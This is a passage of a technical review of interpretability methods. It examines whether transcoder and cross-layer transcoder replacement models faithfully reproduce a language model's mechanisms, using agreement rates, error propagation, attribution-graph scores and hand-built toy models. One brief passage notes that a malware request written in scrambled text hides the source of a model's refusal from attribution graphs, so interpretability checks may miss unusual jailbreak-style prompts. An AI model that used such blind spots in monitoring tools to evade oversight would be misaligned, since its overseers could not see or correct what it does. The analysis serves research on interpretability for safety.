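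The 50% probably understates agreement on ordinary text, because the confidence limit removes the easiest tokens, on which almost any replacement would agree. Requiring the original to be correct probably raises the score somewhat, since two competent models are more likely to agree on the right answer than on the same wrong one, but this effect is presumably smaller. If, to use invented numbers, a fifth of all tokens were as hard as these and the replacement agreed on 98% of the rest, its overall agreement would be about 88%.

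Because the test includes only tokens that the original predicted correctly, it also counts every disagreement as an error by the replacement, even if the replacement only picked the other word in a near tie. If the document had continued with that other word, the original would have been wrong and the test would have excluded the token.

CLTs scored better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features, and larger CLTs scored better than smaller ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, still gives the headline figure of about 50% agreement on prompts from the Pile when CLT reconstructions replace every MLP. The sentence giving that figure doesn't mention that the prompts were selected, so a reader could easily take it for a rate on ordinary text. *Cross-Layer TopK*, from the same month, compares ways of training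 CLTs for an 8-billion-parameter model, but mainly by reconstruction error and by how much of an attribution graph the features account for, which are different tests from token agreement.

### Nearly perfect agreement on memory prompts

Two other studies from 2026 report agreement above 90%, though in much easier settings. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that let a language model store facts about a user and retrieve them in later conversations. The model extracts facts from a conversation (Write), decides whether to add, update, delete or keep stored facts (Manage), and answers questions from what it has stored (Read). The researchers traced features through each stage in four Qwen-3 models with per-layer transcoders. As a check, they compared the top tokens of the original and replacement models on 50 prompts per stage.

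| Qwen-3 model | Top-token agreement | Average KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| 4 billion | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| 8 billion | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| 14 billion | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

Each model was tested on 150 prompts, 50 for each of three stages, so the best score, 98.7%, is 148 matches and the worst, 97.3%, is 146. Each prompt also tests only one position, where the model fills in the answer on an unfinished line of structured output. In the Manage stage, the prompt names the four permitted answers. The check doesn't test running text, so the earlier calculation for 50 tokens in a row would hold for this replacement only if it did equally well there.

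The divergences show that the two mismatches in the smallest model were close calls. Its average of 0.0004 nats over 150 prompts makes a total of 0.06. Overturning a favourite with 90% against 5% takes 0.46 nats, more than seven times the total for the whole set. (Mao and colleagues computed the divergence over the 100 highest-scoring tokens only, but the rest should make little difference when the answer is this constrained.)

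Divergences this small are surprising for a model in which transcoders replace all 28 MLPs, but the transcoders' errors may have been added back. Mao and colleagues add them back in the local replacement models they use to build circuits, but they don't say whether they also did so in the agreement check. If they did, the outputs would match by construction, and the few mismatches could come from rounding, since all the experiments used a low-precision number format. The term "replacement model" doesn't settle the matter, because in the software library the study cites for its circuit tracing, described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an object called ReplacementModel bundles the original model with its transcoders.

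This uncertainty matters because Mao and colleagues use the agreement rate to support a conclusion about mechanism. In the smallest model, removing the ten most important Manage features changed the probability of the answer by 26 percentage points more than removing random features did. For Write and Read, the difference was about one point or less. The researchers infer that the smallest model makes memory decisions before it has detectable circuits for handling the facts themselves. They argue that 98.7% agreement rules out poor transcoders as the reason they found no such circuits.

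Output agreement can't rule out the possibility that the model has a mechanism for extracting facts and the transcoders have split it among a hundred weak features. The replacement would then give the right answers, and removing ten features would have little effect. Something like this happens in the 8-billion-parameter model, where removing 100 Write features instead of ten raised the effect from 22 to 36 points. Results from a second model family support the study's conclusion better. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3, with different transcoders, the effects were 27 points for Manage and 5 or 6 for the other stages. A peculiarity of one set of transcoders is less likely to explain a pattern that appears with both sets.

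### A baseline that already agrees on most tokens

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, measured agreement on 5 million tokens and included the kind of baselines that make such a figure meaningful. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning before it answers. It began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the researchers wanted to know what the additional training had changed. Their replacement model keeps the older model's MLPs and adds a small transcoder $T$ to each, so that

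$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x)$$

Attention and everything else come from the reasoning model, so the transcoders, which the paper calls adapters, only have to learn the difference between the two sets of MLPs. The test text also came from the reasoning model.

| Model compared with the reasoning model | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Base model, unmodified | 39.2% |
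| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| With adapters, 0.1 active features per layer on average | 13.6% |
| With adapters, 10 active features per layer on average | 9.2% |
| With fully retrained MLPs instead of adapters | 8.5% |

The unmodified base model agrees with the reasoning model on 60.8% of tokens because, as Hu and colleagues explain, many tokens are easy to predict. That is higher than the 50% for the largest CLT, but the two percentages can't be used to rank the methods, since the base model was never meant to imitate the reasoning model and the test includes all the easy tokens.

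The version with the base model's MLPs and no adapters agrees on 71.5% of tokens but shows little sign of reasoning. Its answers are only slightly longer than the base model's, and its accuracy improves moderately on some of the mathematics tests. Much of the behaviour that distinguishes the reasoning model must therefore depend on a minority of tokens, such as the "wait" it writes when it stops to reconsider, and an average over all tokens gives these the same weight as any others.

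The adapters are better judged against the baselines than by their raw error. The error is 28.5% without adapters and 8.5% with fully retrained MLPs, which don't have to be sparse or readable. The sparsest adapters close about three quarters of that gap, and the densest close 96.5%. The 8.5% error that remains with the retrained MLPs probably has little to do with readability. Hu and colleagues expected some error because they trained the adapters on 50,000 reasoning transcripts from another model, whereas the reasoning model had learned from 800,000 transcripts from DeepSeek-R1.

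The study also has the replacement write long responses, from about 4,000 tokens on one mathematics test to 13,000 on another. At an error rate of 9.2%, and assuming independent errors, greedy text would match the original's for about ten tokens on average before the first difference, so the wording almost certainly diverges early. Even so, the replacements match the reasoning model's response lengths and typically recover 50% to 90% of the accuracy it gained from additional training, which shows that task behaviour can be quite similar even when the tokens differ.

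In the replacement, the base model's MLPs still do most of the MLP computation in their original, unreadable form, and the adapters' features account only for what the additional training changed. The adapters were also trained directly to minimize KL divergence from the reasoning model's predictions. Their high agreement shows that a few sparse features can reproduce most of the additional training's effect on the next token, but it doesn't show whether they do so by the same steps as the reasoning model.

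### Two explanations for disagreement

If failed reconstruction points to missed or spurious mechanisms, as Bushnaq and colleagues hold, each wrong token is a sign that something is wrong with the account of how the model works. Ameisen and colleagues are more lenient about their 50%. They call full replacement a "hard" evaluation, because a single error anywhere in the computation can severely degrade the result. Their 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, since the first layer has none. Suppose the substitute for each MLP spoils the top token only 4% of the time, independently of the others, and later layers never repair the damage. The chance that all 17 leave it intact is

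$$0.96^{17} \approx 0.50$$

Real errors are not independent, but the example shows that 50% agreement doesn't mean each substitute is wrong half the time. A replacement could get half of the hard tokens wrong even if its account of each layer is right in 96 cases out of 100.

The two readings overlap, because every reconstruction error is in some sense a part of the original's computation that the transcoder failed to capture, but a researcher should respond to them differently. If a particular mechanism is missing, she should look for it, because explanations of any behaviour that depends on it are wrong. If the errors are small and scattered, the main steps of an explanation may be correct even though the replacement can't compute them accurately enough to produce the original's token.

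Ameisen and colleagues also use measures that give partial credit. Their attribution graphs contain error nodes for whatever the features failed to reconstruct. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt instead of to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the original completes with "telephone", the CLT graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. The graph from per-layer transcoders scores 0.37 and 0.78. The CLT is clearly better only on the replacement score, which gives a path no credit once it reaches an error node.

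Partial credit is reasonable when errors are scattered, but a good average isn't enough when the missing part is the one that matters. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show where the refusal came from. The local replacement model still refuses because it includes the errors, but its readable features don't explain the refusal, so the first reading is the right one for this prompt.

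### Telling the explanations apart

The original model's confidence helps in interpreting a token that differs. Small scattered errors should mostly change the top token in near ties, while a missing mechanism can change a prediction that the original made with 90% confidence. Researchers could report agreement separately for different gaps between the original's top two tokens. The 50% result combines all predictions below 80% confidence, so the disagreements could be mostly near ties or include many cases where the original clearly favoured one token.

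Failures caused by a missing mechanism should also differ in content from scattered errors. A replacement that lacks the mechanism for closing brackets would repeatedly fail on brackets, including easy ones, and do well elsewhere. Scattered errors would show no such pattern after adjusting for how hard each token is. Someone with a few hundred disagreements could sort them by topic, grammar and position and look for groups where the replacement fails more often than the tokens' difficulty predicts.

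A more direct test corrects the errors one layer at a time. On a prompt where the replacement picks the wrong token, the test adds back the difference between the original's MLP output and the transcoder's estimate at a single layer. If only the correction at layer 7, for example, restores the right token, the transcoder probably missed something specific there. If a correction at almost any layer is enough, the original prediction was probably fragile and the combined error just large enough to change it. Some prompts might need corrections at many layers together, which is harder to interpret because the missing mechanism could extend over several layers.

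As a control, researchers could run the original model and add random noise to each MLP's output, using a vector of the same length as the transcoder's error at that point. If the noise changes the top token as often as the transcoders do, the disagreement rate mainly reflects the size of the errors. If the transcoders change it more often, their errors fall in directions that the later layers use, which would suggest that the transcoders missed or distorted a mechanism.

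*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives evidence that the size of the errors isn't all that matters. It tests an alternative to transcoders that uses the original model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones at each position and passing the result through a trained linear correction. On Gemma 3 4B and several other models, this alternative reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original's. The paper concludes that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but isn't relevant to the model's behaviour.

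As in the comparison between transcoders and parameter decomposition, the training target may explain part of this result. The researchers trained the linear corrections partly to reduce the KL divergence, and a correction trained this way can leave its errors just as large but move them into directions that hardly affect the next token. Training the transcoders to reduce the KL divergence as well would show how much of the neurons' advantage remains.

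## Whether the internal activations match

Comparing tokens tests only the final output. Researchers can also record the original model's activations and compare them, layer by layer, with what the transcoders produce. This test is stricter because, as with the sorting programs, two procedures with the same result usually differ in their intermediate steps. It still does not show how each layer computes its output from its input.

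### The size of the errors

Researchers usually report reconstruction error relative to the size of the activations. A common form, with $y$ as the MLP's true output and $\hat{y}$ as the estimate, is

$$E = \frac{\text{mean of } \|\hat{y} - y\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|y\|^2}$$

Normalised error is 0% for a perfect copy and would be 100% for a transcoder that always returned zero. Ameisen and colleagues report an error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features and used 88 per token. The error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, even though that CLT had 30 million features and used 235 per token.

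These errors are larger than they sound. If the percentages are ratios of squared lengths, as in the formula, the error is about 34% as long as the MLP output for the 18-layer model ($\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$) and about 47% as long for Haiku.

### How errors compound

These percentages presumably describe how well the CLTs do on the original model's activations. In a full replacement model, earlier errors also change each transcoder's input. For a per-layer transcoder, let $x$ be the MLP's input in the original model and $\hat{x}$ the input at the same point in the replacement. The gap between the two models' outputs at that layer is

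$$\text{TC}(\hat{x}) - \text{MLP}(x) = \underbrace{\text{TC}(x) - \text{MLP}(x)}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\text{TC}(\hat{x}) - \text{TC}(x)}_{\text{effect of earlier errors}}$$

Standard training reduces only the reconstruction error. The transcoder never learns how to respond to inputs that contain errors, so a small change in the input could wrongly switch features on or off.

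The total error depends heavily on how later layers change the errors they receive. Suppose each of 17 transcoders adds an error of size 1 in the same direction. If later layers leave the errors unchanged, the total is 17. If each layer enlarges the error it receives by 10%, the total is about 40, and if each layer shrinks it by 10%, the total is about 8.

Real models may amplify some errors and shrink others. In many language models, including the 18-layer one, the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, so an early contribution becomes relatively small unless later layers amplify it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a model therefore has to keep amplifying information that later layers still use. An error in the same direction as that information would presumably grow with it, while other errors would fade.

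### Testing transcoders with and without each other's errors

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much these inherited errors matter in their four-layer model. They tested replacements under three protocols:

- **Clean-input:** they replace all four MLPs, but each transcoder reads the residual stream that the original model computed.
- **Error-propagating:** they replace all four MLPs, and each transcoder reads the stream with the earlier transcoders' errors in it.
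- **Single-layer:** they replace one MLP at a time and leave the rest of the model intact.

A transcoder that reproduced its MLP exactly would have no errors to pass on, so a perfectly faithful replacement should score about the same under all three protocols. The researchers trained separate sets of transcoders under each protocol, with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer. They trained them to match the original model's final predictions, whereas standard transcoders are trained to match each MLP's output. The table shows how much the cross-entropy loss rose above the original model's 2.71.

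| Replacement | Test | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs trained on clean inputs | Clean-input | 0.18 at best |
| PLTs trained on clean inputs | Error-propagating | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| PLTs trained with errors passed on | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| PLTs trained with errors passed on | Clean-input | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| PLTs trained one layer at a time | Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| PLTs trained one layer at a time | All four in place at once | 0.56 to 0.99 |
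| Parameter decomposition | Any of the three | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Per-layer transcoders perform well on clean inputs, the condition they were trained for. Loss rises by 0.18 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 6.7% to 5.6%. When each layer's errors are passed on to later layers, transcoders trained on clean inputs lower that probability to between 0.2% and 0.4%. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

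More surprisingly, transcoders trained with earlier transcoders' errors passed on to them get worse when those errors are removed. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to later transcoders compensating for earlier ones. If the transcoder at layer 1 always writes too little in some direction, the one at layer 2 can learn to add the missing amount. Together they produce good predictions, but on a clean input the layer 2 transcoder corrects an error that isn't there. Some of its features therefore represent a correction that the original model never makes, and someone reading them as a description of the original would be misled.

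The failure in the other direction is weaker evidence of a wrong mechanism, because transcoders trained only on clean inputs may simply be fragile when their inputs contain errors. Compensation is also less of a concern for standard transcoders like those of Ameisen and colleagues. They are trained to match each MLP's own output, so correcting for another layer's error would raise the loss.

The transcoders trained one layer at a time give a rough measure of how much errors compound. If the increases from replacing each MLP alone added up, replacing all four would raise the loss by 0.52 to 0.76. The actual increase was 0.56 to 0.99. The separate errors therefore account for most of the damage in this shallow model, although errors can grow more in a model with many more layers.

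Parameter decomposition scored about the same under all three protocols, as a faithful replacement should. Its pieces add up to the original weights and pass through the original's nonlinear functions, so it has less room to compute something different. But its training also masks random subsets of pieces in random subsets of matrices, which resembles all three tests and partly explains the stable scores. Under their own protocol, the best transcoders still had a lower loss than parameter decomposition, for example 0.23 above the original's with 16 features per layer. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the difference as an expected consequence of faithfulness, since their method cannot gain from compensating for a particular pattern of errors.

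### Adding the errors back

Ameisen and colleagues want to explain what the original model did on a particular prompt, and accumulated errors would take the replacement away from that computation. Their local replacement model removes the problem for one prompt at a time:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one), its normalisation factors, and every MLP's input and output.
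2. They run the CLT on the recorded inputs to get an estimate $\hat{y}^{\ell,t}$ for each layer $\ell$ and position $t$.
3. They compute the error $\varepsilon^{\ell,t} = y^{\ell,t} - \hat{y}^{\ell,t}$ and store it as a fixed list of numbers.
4. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.
5. They run the CLT version with $\hat{y}^{\ell,t} + \varepsilon^{\ell,t}$ in place of each MLP's output.

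The sum in the last step equals $y^{\ell,t}$, so the first replaced layer gives the same output as the original layer. The next layer therefore receives the same input and gives the same output, and so on up to the token scores. Every activation in the stream matches, and so does the predicted token.

This match is no evidence that the CLT works well. If a CLT returned zero for every input, then $\varepsilon^{\ell,t} = y^{\ell,t}$, and the local replacement model would still predict the same token as the original. If researchers rebuilt the model after each new token, it could write a story identical to the original's with no active features.

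The construction is meant to make the computation simple enough to trace. Once attention and normalisation are fixed, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold at each feature. A feature's input before that threshold is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the stored errors. If a feature receives 10 units, for instance, 6 might come from a feature for the word "Digital", 1 directly from the prompt and 3 from errors. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph.

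If a researcher changes a feature, the stored errors stay the same, but in the original model the corresponding part of the MLP's output could change too. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it further away.

The frozen attention patterns are also copied from the original, and the graph does not explain them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows information going from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Models can attend to the right word using induction heads, parts of attention that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to what followed it.

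### How much of the work the errors do

Since the outputs always match, the useful question is how much of the result comes from features and how much from error nodes. The replacement score and the completeness score both measure this. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each edge without its sign and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1. With these values in a matrix $A$, the total influence of every node on every other is

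$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The term $A$ covers direct connections, $A^2$ covers two-step paths, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights.

A simple chain shows why the two scores differ. Suppose each node gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score averages over the nodes' inputs, so it is 0.80 however long the chain is. The replacement score counts only influence that goes all the way back to the prompt, so it is $0.80^n$ for a chain of $n$ steps, which is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four.

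This explains most of the difference between the two kinds of transcoder on the prompt about examiner interviews. In the simple chain, the CLT's two scores correspond to about 2.2 steps and those of the per-layer transcoders to about 4.0:

$$0.80^{2.2} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.78^{4.0} \approx 0.37$$

Ameisen and colleagues measured similar average path lengths, 2.3 and 3.7, on the prompt about capital cities. The prompts differ and real graphs branch, so this agreement only suggests that the CLT's advantage comes mainly from shorter paths and hardly at all from smaller errors at each step. Shorter paths are good evidence of faithfulness only if the original model also takes fewer steps. If the CLT has combined several of the original's steps into one, its replacement score rises but its account of the mechanism becomes less accurate.

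The scores also fall when researchers simplify a graph to make it easier to read, because the nodes they remove then count as errors. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and the default version with 55 nodes had 0.70.

Neither score measures everything a graph leaves unexplained. The frozen attention patterns don't count as errors, so a graph like the one for "Aunt Sally" could score well while omitting the decisive step. Wrong feature labels don't produce error nodes either, though Ameisen and colleagues name the labels people give to features as a major source of error, since they are usually too coarse to describe exactly when a feature is active.

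An average score can also hide a complete failure on one prompt, such as the malware request in scrambled capitals, where error nodes obscure the source of the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the request is unlike typical prompts and the CLT probably predicts the model's activity poorly on it. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because people who try to get around a model's refusals deliberately write unusual prompts. A CLT with a small average error on ordinary text could still miss most of what the model does on those prompts.

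### When reconstruction and predictions disagree

An error's effect on the next token depends on more than its size. Suppose an MLP's true output is (10, 10) and the later layers use only the first number. An estimate of (9, 10) has a squared error of 1 and changes the prediction, while an estimate of (10, 6) has a squared error of 16 and doesn't change it.

For a small error $e$ in one layer's output, the general relationship is

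$$\text{squared error} = e^{\top}e, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} G\, e, \qquad G = J^{\top}\left(\text{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right)J$$

Here $p$ is the original model's distribution over the next token, and $J$ gives the change in each token's score for a small change in each number of the layer's output. Reconstruction error weights all directions equally, while $G$ weights only those that affect the prediction.

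In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, pruned neurons with a trained linear correction beat transcoders on KL divergence but not on reconstruction, so the two measures can disagree. Without the correction, the neurons of Gemma 3 4B did poorly on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found with neurons in their own models. The Gemma neurons' fraction of variance unexplained, a normalised reconstruction error, was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Adding further terms to the linear correction, such as a direct connection from the layer's input, reduced the reconstruction error without improving the KL divergence.

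For the texts in the test, this supports the paper's conclusion that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to behaviour. But a direction that has no effect on those texts may matter on others, and a low KL divergence would not reveal this. Replacement scores don't show which method is better either. At 10 to 100 active units, the neuron graphs scored lower than graphs from the Gemma Scope family of transcoders, but not lower than graphs from another type of transcoder.

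Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that a replacement should reconstruct activations perfectly. Because models store many concepts in overlapping directions, some activity in a layer may be interference that later layers ignore, and a replacement that copied it would contain parts with no function. They don't normally train their decomposition to match hidden activations, and its error on them was 0.41. Adding that training reduced the error only to 0.33, so the other training goals had already produced most of the internal match that direct training could achieve.

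### Low internal error in layers that depend on each other

A replacement can also have low error at every layer even though its parts work properly only together. Hu and colleagues found this with their transcoder adapters, which add sparse features to a base model's MLPs to imitate a reasoning model. They measured error as the squared difference between the two models' hidden states (the residual stream after each layer), divided by the squared length of the reasoning model's state. These errors aren't comparable with the CLT's 11.5%, because the residual stream also contains the embeddings and attention outputs.

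Hu and colleagues considered this error hard to interpret by itself, so they also built mixed models. Each mixed model used adapter layers for the first $k$ layers, the final $k$ layers or a single layer, and the reasoning model's own layers for the rest. With 28 layers there are $2^{28}$ such mixtures, about 268 million, so nobody can test them all. During training, the researchers approximated this with a bridging loss, which penalises differences in predictions when the computation switches from one model to the other. With $h_\ell$ and $\hat{h}_\ell$ as the hidden states of the reasoning model and the replacement after layer $\ell$, and $F_{>\ell}$ and $\hat{F}_{>\ell}$ as their remaining layers, the loss is

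$$\sum_{\ell} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p \,\|\, F_{>\ell}(\hat{h}_\ell)\right) + \sum_{\ell} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p \,\|\, \hat{F}_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\right)$$

To save computation, they sampled one switching point at each training step.

With the bridging loss, every mixed model had a lower KL divergence than the full replacement, and the divergence fell steadily as the mixed model used more of the reasoning model's own layers. Hu and colleagues conclude that each adapter layer approximates its own target and doesn't rely on later layers to fix its errors. The results for the first $k$ and final $k$ layers are partly a product of training, because the bridging loss covers exactly those mixtures. It doesn't cover replacing a single middle layer, so the good results there are better evidence for their conclusion.

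Without the bridging loss, the hidden-state error stayed very low, but the KL divergence of the mixed models rose substantially. The increase was largest when adapters replaced the final $k$ layers. In that mixture, the adapters receive the reasoning model's exact hidden states instead of the slightly wrong ones they received in training. Their predictions got worse with more accurate inputs, as happened with Bushnaq and colleagues' transcoders when they no longer received each other's errors. The likely explanation in both cases is that the layers had adjusted to one another. This happened even though the adapters' training still penalised the hidden-state error at every layer, so a small error at every layer doesn't show that each adapter layer does the same computation as the layer it replaces.

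Hu and colleagues also checked whether the features respond to the same inputs in both models. If a feature was active on, say, 2% of inputs in the replacement, they found the 2% of inputs on which it was most active when computed from the reasoning model's hidden states, and measured the overlap. When they repeated this with the base model's hidden states, the overlap was substantially lower. The features therefore respond to something that is clearer in the reasoning model's states than in the base model's, although this doesn't show that the reasoning model uses it the way the replacement does.

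When the models wrote long responses, the researchers cut off any response in which a repeated pattern took up more than a quarter of a 200-token stretch. Averaged over four benchmarks, this happened in 0.2% of the reasoning model's responses, 3.3% with the densest adapters, 12.0% with the sparsest, and 31.6% without adapters. The densest adapters also had slightly lower internal error than the sparser ones, so over thousands of tokens, text quality roughly followed the internal match. A reader with only a few paragraphs would probably have missed this, since even the sparsest adapters completed 88% of their responses without getting stuck in a loop.

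## Models with known workings, where outputs match and mechanisms differ

Nobody knows the mechanisms of a large language model in enough detail to check a replacement against them. Even when the activations match closely at every layer, researchers can only infer whether the same steps produced them. But if a model is small enough for a researcher to choose every weight by hand, she knows what each neuron computes, so she can train a transcoder on the model and compare the transcoder's features with the neurons.

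Experiments on models with known workings can prove that a kind of error is possible, and they often show why training leads to it. They are weaker evidence of how common the error is in real language models, which have far more varied inputs and more complicated mechanisms.

### A feature for one repeated data point

The small case that Olah constructed uses a model that computes absolute values. Its input is a list of numbers $x_i$, and it has two ReLU neurons for each of them:

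$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i) = |x_i|$$

For $x_i = -0.6$, one neuron returns 0 and the other returns 0.6. Each neuron depends on at most one number in the list. Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the original's neurons.

Olah then added a special data point that came up again and again:

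$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$$

When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder also learned a feature for this one point, which Olah calls a datapoint feature. It adds the following to the output, where $k$ and $b$ are constants:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(k\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Suppose $k = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the point $p$, $p \cdot x = 3$, so the feature activates at 1 and writes (1, 1, 1), which is correct. On an input with a single 1 and otherwise zeros, $p \cdot x$ is at most 1 and the feature stays inactive. On $p$, this one feature produces the output that would otherwise take three. The original model has no such neuron and treats $p$ like any other input.

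The transcoder's features for the first three numbers also changed and are no longer active on $p$. The feature for $x_1$ might become $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$, which is zero on $p$ and still correct when $x_1$ is the only nonzero input. But it returns 0.4 instead of 0.8 on (0.8, 0.8, 0), and 0.4 instead of 0 on (0, −0.8, 0). Olah's trained features presumably make smaller errors than this invented one. Still, any feature that is active when $x_1 = 1$ alone and inactive on $p$ must also depend on $x_2$ or $x_3$, unlike the original's neurons for $x_1$.

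The two models also respond differently to small changes near $p$. If $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the original lowers only the first output. With the constants above, the datapoint feature lowers all three outputs to 0.9. Olah found that penalising such differences during training, which he calls Jacobian matching, largely removed the datapoint feature.

A transcoder memorises a point that the original did not only if the point is repeated in the transcoder's training data and training rewards sparse activations. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features formed. A rough calculation shows why. If $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data and each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss, using one feature instead of three lowers the average loss by $2r\lambda$. This reduction is zero if either factor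 is zero, and it must be large enough to outweigh any added error elsewhere.

To detect these features, Olah compared what a feature $f$ writes on $p$, here $y_f(p)$, with what a feature for a single number would write:

$$m(f) = \text{ReLU}\left(y_f(p) \cdot \frac{p}{\|p\|} - \max_{j \le 3} y_f(p)_j\right)$$

A feature that writes (1, 1, 1) scores $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.73$, while one that writes (1, 0, 0) scores zero because $0.58 - 1$ is negative. Olah describes the measure as crude and asks readers to treat the whole note as preliminary, low-confidence work.

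Language models probably memorise some passages that appear many times in their training data, and a transcoder should then have features for those passages. The absolute-value model shows why such a feature is hard to interpret. The passage was probably common in the transcoder's training data too, so the feature could reflect memorisation by the original model or only by the transcoder.

### Two steps replaced by a lookup table

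A datapoint feature gives the wrong account of a single layer. Cross-layer transcoders can also leave a layer's work out of the account altogether, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates with a hand-built model of the logical function

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each of the four inputs is +1 for true or −1 for false, so there are only 16 possible inputs. The model has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

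$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one, which combines their results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, then $e$ and $h$ are both 1, the other two neurons are 0, and $i = 1$, so the statement is true. If $c$ changes to 1, it equals $d$, so $h$ drops to 0 and $i$ does too. The second layer never uses $a$, $b$, $c$ or $d$ directly.

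The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on this model. It reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs, but with enough sparsity pressure, no second-layer features were active. The CLT had learned a lookup table in which eight first-layer features produced both layers' outputs. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the statement is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

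A formula written by hand shows how the answer can come straight from the inputs:

$$i = \sum_{\pm,\pm} \text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\big)$$

The sum has four terms, one for each combination of signs. On the example above, the term with $(a-b)-(c-d)-3$ is $2+2-3=1$ and the others are zero. Each term acts as one entry in a lookup table. The formula gives the right answer on all 16 inputs without computing either XOR separately.

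An attribution graph based on this CLT would show the inputs producing the answer directly. In the original model, the answer depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and the researchers point out that cutting the connection between the two layers stops the model from computing it. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read only those four intermediate values, as the original's neuron does. Per-layer transcoders can't bypass these values as the CLT does, because their first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

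Both replacements therefore scored perfectly on the output test and the layer-by-layer test, but only one had the right mechanism. Olah argues that two sorting programs with the same memory after every step would probably be the same program. That argument doesn't apply to a CLT, because its first-layer features can set the contents of later layers in advance.

### Why extra decoders cost so little

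The researchers trace the shortcut to the sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the concatenated vector has a length of only $\sqrt{N}$, whereas the lengths for separate features at each layer would add up to $N$.

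The tanh function reduces the extra cost further. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and the quantity inside the tanh is 2:

- The feature by itself costs $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$.
- A second decoder of the same length raises the cost to $\tanh(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.99$, an increase of 0.03.
- A second feature at the later layer would cost another 0.96.

For a CLT that simply limits the number of active features, extra decoders are free.

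Shallow solutions can need many more features as the computation grows. For a statement that joins $n$ XORs with AND, a lookup table of this kind needs $2^n$ entries, while the two-step method needs $2n+1$ neurons. With two XORs the table is smaller, at four entries against five neurons, but with 20 it needs more than a million entries against 41 neurons. The researchers accept that lookup tables may be infeasible for more complicated inputs, and a CLT would then have to represent the intermediate steps. But a lookup table can be practical where the computation is simple or where a few inputs make up much of the data.

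The explanation fits the Boolean model imperfectly. When the statement is true, the CLT uses one feature while the original uses three neurons. On the other inputs, the CLT uses two or three features while the original uses one neuron or none. Over all 16 inputs, the CLT averages about two active features and the original averages 1.25 active neurons. A CLT that copied those neurons would apparently have been sparser, provided it had a constant term to supply the average output. The shortcut incurs little penalty, but that may not fully explain why the CLT learned it here.

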